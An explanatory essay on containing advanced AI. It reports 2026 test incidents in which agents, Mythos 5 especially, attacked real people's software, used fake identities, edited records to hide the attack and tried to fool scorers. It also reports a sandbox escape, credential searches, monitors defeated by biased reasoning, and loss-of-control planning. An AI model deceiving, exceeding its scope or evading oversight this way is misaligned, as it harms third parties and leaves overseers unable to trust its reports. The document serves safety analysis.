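The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had a similar incident that July, but it had given its agents internet access on purpose. It wanted them to be able to download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. It also ran them with the developers' filters against hacking switched off.

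AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. It submitted malicious code to a public project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

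AISI says this was not a sandbox escape. The barrier between the agents and its own systems held, and no agent tried to break it. Outside that barrier, the only limit on the agents was an expectation that they would use the internet to help with the exercise and leave strangers alone. AISI had not told them to avoid social engineering, because that had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. Nothing physically enforced the restriction on the use of StarLink maize either, but its growers had signed agreements.

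The open connection also let runs contaminate one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. AISI could not have prevented this just by giving each agent a separate computer, because the agents communicated through a public website.

On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour. That was much faster than at OpenAI, but the alert came from general network monitoring, and AISI had no monitoring of the test itself for actions outside its scope. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider this quickly enough.

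In some runs, a faulty prompt made matters worse by leading the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the permitted scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, as happened at OpenAI, but it also saw models break rules in runs where the task could be solved legitimately.

AISI now requires a specific reason for granting internet access, and is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. It also scanned around 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations for behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

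### What Mythos 5 said when asked

AISI's researchers then studied the supply-chain attack in more detail in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). A model on a long task works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated responses to its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

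With about four of these facts added, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 added, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the attack rate is wide, from about 3% to 31%. Developers normally put such instructions in the task prompt, where a model might follow them more reliably.

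Most of the other models had the same inconsistency to a lesser degree. Six of the seven tested, including Mythos 5, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear inconsistency between their answers and their actions.

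Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than the others for treating the maintainer as simulated. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. All the invalid reasons the researchers found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated.

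A developer that interviews a model about right and wrong may therefore learn little about what it will do many hours into a difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long tasks, but they could not test this because they lacked details of the training.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that Anthropic and AISI differ on why newer Claude models attacked less. Anthropic suspects better training, and has some evidence that more alignment exercises during training reduce biased reasoning. AISI thinks the improvement may partly reflect the models' growing awareness of being tested. Both explanations could be true, but only better training would make a model safer when nobody is testing it.

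### Meta, Google and a shared supplier

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had attacked another company's systems during a test. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had given the model internet access, and that an outside company, Irregular, was testing both Meta's and Anthropic's models. Google also confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into real companies' systems during testing, and a September 2026 Indian Express article, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, put the number at three.

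Irregular's role resembles an industry-wide common-cause failure, because one careless habit at a shared supplier can expose two competing developers. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without filters.

### Missing barriers and the model's conduct

Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and this is very probably right. No model had to break through a barrier, and a simple check for an open connection would have revealed the fault before the exercise started. These incidents are therefore even weaker evidence than OpenAI's that good containment would fail.

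Some people conclude that engineers should concentrate on the environment a model runs in. Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace told TechRadar after the OpenAI incident that developers can't rely on a model to respect limits, so the surrounding infrastructure must enforce them. AISI (2026) likewise wrote in October that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave.

But a barrier that depends on correct configuration will sometimes be missing, and Anthropic itself says that Claude should behave appropriately when other safeguards fail. The two positions address different parts of the same calculation. The risk in any exercise is the chance that the connection is open multiplied by the chance that the model does harm if it is. As an illustration, imagine that one exercise in 100 is left online by mistake. With the 80% rate from Anthropic's simulation, the risk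 is

0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008

or 8 in 1,000. Replacing Mythos 5 with a model that has a 30% rate reduces this to 3 in 1,000. Keeping Mythos 5 but catching nine in ten open connections reduces it to 0.8 in 1,000, so for tests of this kind, checking the connection is the better first step.

At AISI, however, the connection was open by design, so the first factor was 1. It is also 1 for any agent that a business puts to work online, since the agent needs the connection to do its job. The simulated rates are probably far too high for ordinary work, because they come from a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. The true rate still depends on the model's conduct and on any monitoring around it.

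The configuration error may also have weakened both safeguards, the barrier and the models' judgement. It removed the barrier, and it made the instructions about internet access false, which gave the models a reason to treat anything they could reach as part of a simulation. Mythos 5 continued when that reason became much weaker, so confusion cannot fully explain its behaviour. Even so, a developer who relies on a model's judgement should at least avoid giving it false information about where it is.

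Monitoring might catch what the other safeguards miss. Anthropic tested its current monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. It found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, and that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Biased reasoning can therefore defeat both the model's own restraint and the monitor meant to detect when that restraint fails.

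So far, the models have concealed their actions poorly, which has helped investigators. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) notes that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning, and argues that developers should protect their recording systems as carefully as other critical security equipment. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2 December 2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

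### METR's review of the risk report

The incidents also raised the question of how dangerous Anthropic's models were overall. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that existing safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the report's rating for the risk from misalignment rose from "very low" to "low".

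METR reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

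Reassurance of that kind weakens as models become more capable, just as the case for testing them in an imperfect box does.

The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part. It did neither, and the reviewers say they did not change any conclusions. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had signed a separate agreement that gave METR much wider access to transcripts and staff to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR also planned to review the AISI incident.

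Better access will not solve every problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Outside evaluators of AI have no equivalent of the leak limit that a reactor inspector checks measurements against. Cotra also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that they slowed some of their training after the incidents in order to improve safety.

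### The European Commission's inquiries

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). According to a Bloomberg report of 4 December, relayed by Reuters, the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

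The Commission has had the power to act under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

It is less certain that the law covers what happened. The Act exempts some research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the companies' internal testing. If they are right, the Commission could regulate a model once it is on sale but not the tests in which it broke into other companies' systems, even though developers run many of those tests with the filters switched off.

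## Restricting powerful AI models or living with their spread

OpenAI and Anthropic built their test environments to contain AI systems. A developer may also want to limit a capability, such as hacking, to a group of trusted users. That requires keeping everyone else from getting anything equivalent, which is closer to containment in Suleyman's wider sense. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of the Mythos 5 model that later attacked real systems during tests.

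### An escape on request

Mythos Preview became known partly for a sandbox escape that it was instructed to attempt. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to try to escape from a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model got onto the open internet from a system that was supposed to reach only a few chosen services, and the researcher received an unexpected email while in a park.

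The model then posted details of its method, without being asked, on several hard-to-find but public websites, apparently to show that it had succeeded. Anthropic adds that the sandbox was separate from the system that held the model's weights, the trained parameters it would need to operate independently of the company. The model never showed that it could reach them.

The test is good evidence of what the model could do, but it tells us little about whether the model would break out without being told to. Some behavior by earlier versions is more worrying in that respect. They searched for login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, though nobody had told them to break out, and sometimes did so after a warning not to work around an obstacle. In fewer than one interaction in 100,000, they also appeared to hide actions they had recognized as disallowed. Anthropic found no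 clear cases of such concealment in the final version.

Outside testers found that Mythos Preview was good at escaping from sandboxes with known weaknesses or configuration errors, but it found no new way out of one that was up to date and properly configured. That fits Khlaaf's criticism that OpenAI's sandbox was never truly sealed. However, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown weaknesses three months after these results came out.

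Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs. Staff likewise gave Mythos Preview more freedom and watched it less closely. Before wide internal use began on 24 February, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking the model's alignment, a step it had never taken before. The company still did not realise how risky the early versions were.

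### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks without human help. The company says its safety policy did not require the restriction, so a developer with the same policy and a greater need for revenue could have sold access to the model.

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with more than 40 further organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It monitored the partners for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because a filter would also have hampered legitimate security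 work. It therefore relied mostly on its choice of partners to prevent misuse.

Vetting users does little to stop a model from acting recklessly on its own. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that policymakers should consider the risk of losing control of Mythos Preview, not only the risk of misuse. Anthropic partly shared this concern, since it urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that was hard to reverse.

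By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, roughly quadrupling the number of places from which access could leak. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and people to eventually need the most advanced tools of this kind. A restriction would be hard to enforce with that many users.

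### How long the lead lasted

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about three weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Ten runs are too few to show which model is better. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second one that no model had finished before, so Anthropic may have kept some lead.

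OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5 too, so the model's release did not end the restriction. The public version had strict safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) describes a more permissive version for vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. Two companies now held roughly the same capability, and containing it depended on both.

Open-weight models are a better test, because anyone can download them. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China cites an unnamed American developer, which reported in September that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

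Three other sources estimate how far open models trail closed ones: AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, *How far behind are open models?*, and *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

| Source | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Individual hacking skills | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
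| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking overall | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

The gap looks larger on private benchmarks, perhaps because some models were trained on the public questions or close copies of them. For hacking, the best current estimate of the gap is probably six to seven months, since it is the most recent and covers GLM-5.3, Zhipu's leading model. That estimate would put GLM-5.3 at about the level of Mythos Preview or slightly below it. The September finding concerned only one skill, building attacks, so both estimates could be right.

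The restriction on Mythos Preview therefore made people outside the vetted group wait roughly five to seven months before they could download a model with comparable skill. The length of the next delay may depend on a few Chinese companies, since it would grow if they stopped publishing their best weights. The House report notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

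Anthropic has since begun selling the same capability with filters. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one underlying model, offered as Mythos 5.2 to vetted users and as Fable 5.2 to the public, with safeguards that limit what Fable will do in risky areas. The American government also placed export controls on both product lines, then lifted them after Anthropic added safeguards. SC Media UK points out that limits on one company may achieve less and less as similar abilities appear elsewhere. The developer Sakana AI advertises a system that switches to other models when one becomes restricted.

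### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban a user, improve a filter or withdraw the model. AISI says that a developer loses these options permanently once it publishes the weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users with the weights can often undo that training. The House report puts the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. AISI got past refusals in DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, without retraining it, by repeating a refused request a few times.

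Some researchers are looking for a safeguard inside the model, the equivalent of biocontainment. One method is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for open models of proteins, but that someone who had the missing data might be able to undo it with further training.

Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* replies that few people could run a model as large as Mythos even if they had its weights, because the hardware is so expensive, so the weights would give better tools to the best attackers but not to ordinary teenagers. This is a fair point about owning the hardware, but renting it by the task is much cheaper. AISI estimates that one attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85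 with older Claude models. Attackers who rent are easier to catch, however, because the hosting company could monitor its customers.

Attackers already use open models. Over a few days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House report, citing public accounts, says the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This doesn't establish whether the attacks would have failed without AI, but keeping Mythos Preview from the attacker did not prevent them.

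### What removal would cost

The House report compares Chinese AI models with telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers, mostly small rural ones, kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees' Republican chairmen expect models to be harder to trace, since a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. They warn that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

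DoorDash, a food delivery company and one of those investigated, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but that DoorDash could stop most of its other uses almost at once. The difficulty of removing such models apparently depends less on how many a company uses than on how deeply it has built them into other systems.

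The chairmen's comparison with Huawei also combines two hazards that need different remedies. One is dependence on suppliers who answer to a rival government. The American open models that the chairmen want would reduce that dependence. The other is a dangerous capability that anyone can download, which would spread just as easily from an American model. Attackers could keep their copies of Chinese models even if every American company removed its own.

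### The case for restricting access

The most developed plan for restriction is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They compare advanced AI with the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track high-end AI chips much as they track fissile material, and developers would protect their models' weights from theft and build in safeguards against misuse. Separately, rival states would deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage such projects.

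Restriction makes most sense where defence is slow or an attack is far easier than stopping it. A hospital can't replace all its old equipment in six months, and an engineered virus, once released, would spread faster than a country could vaccinate its people. Even an imperfect barrier can help in such cases. If a thousand people would misuse a capability and only ten can get it, there will probably be fewer attacks. Chips are also practical to restrict, because only a few companies can make the best ones and nobody can copy a chip by downloading it.

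But containment has to cover more than chips and weights. According to the House report, federal investigators found that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and reproduce some of the models' abilities. In Lampson's terms, this would be a leak through a legitimate channel, since the answers are what the customer pays for. A company can look for suspicious accounts, but any answers it sells will reveal something about the model.

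### The case for broad access

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They prefer resilience to restriction. Resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm, and they think restriction can weaken it by concentrating AI in a few companies. Many users would then depend on the same models, so one failure could affect all of them.

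They also doubt that a model can reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email may come from a salesman or a fraudster, and the text alone may not reveal which. But an email provider can see that someone has sent the same message to 50,000 strangers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to put most defences against misuse in places like email systems, where people can see the context.

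Restrictions can also hurt defenders, which is why Hugging Face had to investigate the July attack with an open model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that its chief executive, Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, calls this overstated, saying that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change tactics in a week.

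Delangue and Papadatos each describe a real part of the problem. A shared defence can protect many organisations at once, as when a browser maker sends out an update, but it protects only those that install it. Delangue's argument is strongest for well-run technology companies like his own, while Papadatos's is strongest for hospitals and small utilities, which get little help from an open model if nobody on the staff has time to use it. Interconnects, which generally defends open models, also acknowledges that the potential for hacking might make it hard to justify releasing the most capable ones.

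### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, takes a position between these two. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner points out that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, so trying to withhold that ability forever means controlling more and more people's computers. But Toner wants society to use the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the point at which almost anyone can have one, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare.

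*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, describes how society could prepare to avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it when it occurs, or remedy the harm afterwards. With hacking, for example, a government could make attacks illegal, help companies to fix their software, and arrange backups and insurance. Bernardi and colleagues expect such measures to matter more as the number of developers grows, because it becomes harder to control what every model can do.

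Project Glasswing was in effect a trial of an adaptation buffer. The partners found flaws faster than anyone could fix them, and Anthropic said the new bottleneck was checking, disclosing and repairing them. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, notes that many systems run for months or years without repairs that are already available.

An invented example shows why the speed of repair matters as much as the length of the delay. Suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable computers receive a repair every *h* months. After a delay of *b* months, the share still vulnerable is

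0.5^(*b*/*h*)

With a six-month delay and *h* = 3, a quarter of the computers are still vulnerable when the attackers catch up. With *h* = 12, about 71% are. Either doubling the delay to a year or making repairs twice as fast would reduce that to 50%. Slow repairers would benefit more from help with repairs than from another few months of secrecy, unless the secrecy has very few downsides.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. A study listed by Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Developers may have to deliver fixes sooner after writing them.

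The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), with guidance from more than 100 experts, finds that resilience measures are uneven and largely untested. It also describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. A six-month buffer is short for testing anything that involves hospitals or power grids, so much of the preparation would have to begin before the dangerous model exists.

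Some governments already seem to assume that restrictions can no longer delay the spread of AI's hacking abilities. Lawfare interprets a call to action from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as meaning that nobody can now limit AI's offensive hacking abilities to well-meaning users. If so, protection against hacking depends mainly on how quickly defenders can improve. Restriction may still be useful in biology, where defences take longer to build.

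### Labels, liability and alternatives

Europe's crop rules rely on labels, compensation and separate supplies of seed, and coexistence with AI would need some equivalent of each.

Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built a model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and sold it under its own name. Customers learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. The House chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product and where they came from. If a model turned out to have a fault, honest companies could use the list to find and replace it. But as with gene-edited crops, buyers would often rely on paperwork, because a company can alter a model and stop mentioning its origin.

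Liability is harder to arrange. American rice farmers could sue Bayer because a single company owned the variety and had the money to pay. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none, so they would have no contract to enforce if one of these models did harm. A government could make the company that deploys a model liable for what the model does, much as France made GM growers liable for mixing. That would encourage companies to choose and test models carefully, but it would have no effect on criminals.

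Alternatives must also remain usable. DoorDash could quickly stop using most of its Chinese models because it had other models and engineers who could make the switch. An organisation that has replaced its staff as well as its software may be unable to use its alternative. A clinic that must switch off a faulty AI system needs people who still know how to do the work. Keeping those people costs money every year, and competitors without them will have lower costs until something goes wrong.

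### AI-generated text among human writing

Text is a clear example of cross-contamination. Developers train language models largely on human writing from the internet, people publish what the models write, and developers later collect some of that output to train new models. In a 2025 study, Graphite, a marketing company, estimated that AI was writing about half of new English-language web articles by late 2024, and that the share then levelled off. The estimate depends on detection software that makes mistakes, and it measures what is published, which may differ greatly from what people read.

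In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested how AI-generated text affects AI itself by training a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and eventually the models produced nonsense. But in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the decline stopped when they added the generated text to the original human data instead of replacing it. The internet is closer to this second experiment, because publishing new AI text does not remove old human writing. Mixing the two is therefore tolerable for training as long as the human supply survives. Survival of the original supply is also the stricter test for crops.

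Developers can filter their data, but a filter works less well as mixing increases. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly discards 5% of human text. If a tenth of the collection is AI text, the share left after filtering is

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2%. If half of the collection is AI text, 9.5% of what remains is AI text. The 5% of human text that the filter discards may not be a random sample either. It might include a lot of plain or formulaic writing, such as that of people working in a second language.

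Writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a fairly clean source of human text. It doesn't show how people write or what they know today, so it becomes less useful for current subjects every year. Historians, survey researchers and teachers have the same difficulty as AI developers, and a small proportion of AI text may matter more to them. A language model can learn from text that is 1% AI-generated, but a researcher studying what people think needs to know which answers came from people.

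The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that a machine can detect that AI generated it. The duty began to apply in August 2026, though legislators gave systems already on the market a few more months. It does not cover tools that only help with standard editing. Publishers must also tell readers when AI has written a text on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

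Marks are easier to keep in an image than in a short piece of text, because rewording the text can remove them. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can also switch the marking off. The rule should help honest publishers and developers separate much of the AI-generated material from human work, but readers will not be able to assume that a person wrote unmarked text. The law sets no tolerance threshold like the 0.9% for crops, and nobody could enforce one without better detection.

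### Products that act against their limits

Crop rules and text labels apply to passive products. Pollen may drift across an isolation distance, but a maize plant does not try to evade the rule. By contrast, OpenAI's agents read about their scorer and tried to fool it, and Mythos 5 edited its own earlier activity to look harmless. An agent like that can cross a boundary that would contain a passive product, and can also falsify the records people use to check whether the boundary held.

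Newer models do not always behave better. Anthropic's recent models took fewer harmful actions in simulations than Mythos 5 did, but AISI found in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. A tolerance threshold is little use for AI agents, because a single agent among thousands can break into a company, whereas a harvest with 0.5% GM material is almost the same as one with none.

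Narayanan and Kapoor think that ordinary security methods can keep AI agents under control. An organisation can give each agent only the access it needs, monitor what it does and install automatic cut-offs. These measures are sensible, but they are a form of containment applied to every agent in use. Coexistence with agents would therefore depend on very many small barriers, run by organisations with less expertise than OpenAI or AISI, and some of those barriers will fail.

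### Recovering after a loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers what to do after a serious failure. It uses the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Cases where recovery is impossible have to be prevented, since no plan would help afterward. Those where recovery is possible but extremely costly need a response plan.

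Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance by an AI. An accident might involve many trading systems that interact too quickly for people to intervene. Circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs installed in advance, suit this case. Examples include the rules that halt a stock market and the system that shuts down a reactor. They work here because the harm stops once the trading systems no longer affect one another. An AI working against its operators may adapt, so people need measures they can escalate, from isolating a few computers to shutting down networks, data centres and finally electricity supplies.

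After stopping the system, responders must also remove the threat before they restore services, since a hidden copy could start again as soon as the power returned. The spread of open-weight models matters most at this stage. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. But if an uncontrolled agent runs on a model that thousands of people have downloaded, responders cannot remove the model. They would have to find the machines running the agent or shut down whatever those machines depend on.

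The largest measures would themselves do terrible harm. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that losing electricity could threaten people on life support and disrupt food supplies across the world. The paper therefore recommends stores of food and medicine, backup power and plans for keeping governments running. These preparations would also save lives in many other disasters and make officials more willing to act. Suppose that shutting down a country's networks would certainly stop an incident, and would do a twentieth as much harm as the incident itself. Officials should then order the shutdown if they think there is more than a 5% chance that the alarm is real. If preparation halves the harm from a shutdown, the threshold falls to 2.5%. At either threshold, most shutdowns would turn out to have been unnecessary, and a government might lose power after the second one.

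Gruetzemacher's framework excludes detection and verification, which may be the hardest parts, given how slowly OpenAI and Anthropic discovered their 2026 incidents. A circuit breaker can't trip if nobody is measuring the signal that triggers it. Gruetzemacher argues that a response should still work when detection is poor, but this is more plausible for a slow accident than for a system that hides its copies.

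Small circuit breakers, such as OpenAI's new rule on pausing tests after severe alerts, are the easiest part of the plan to try now. A company can practise using the rule every month, though this interrupts some work, and find out whether staff actually stop testing. Nobody can rehearse a national power cut in the same way, so the largest measures would probably have their first full test in a real emergency.
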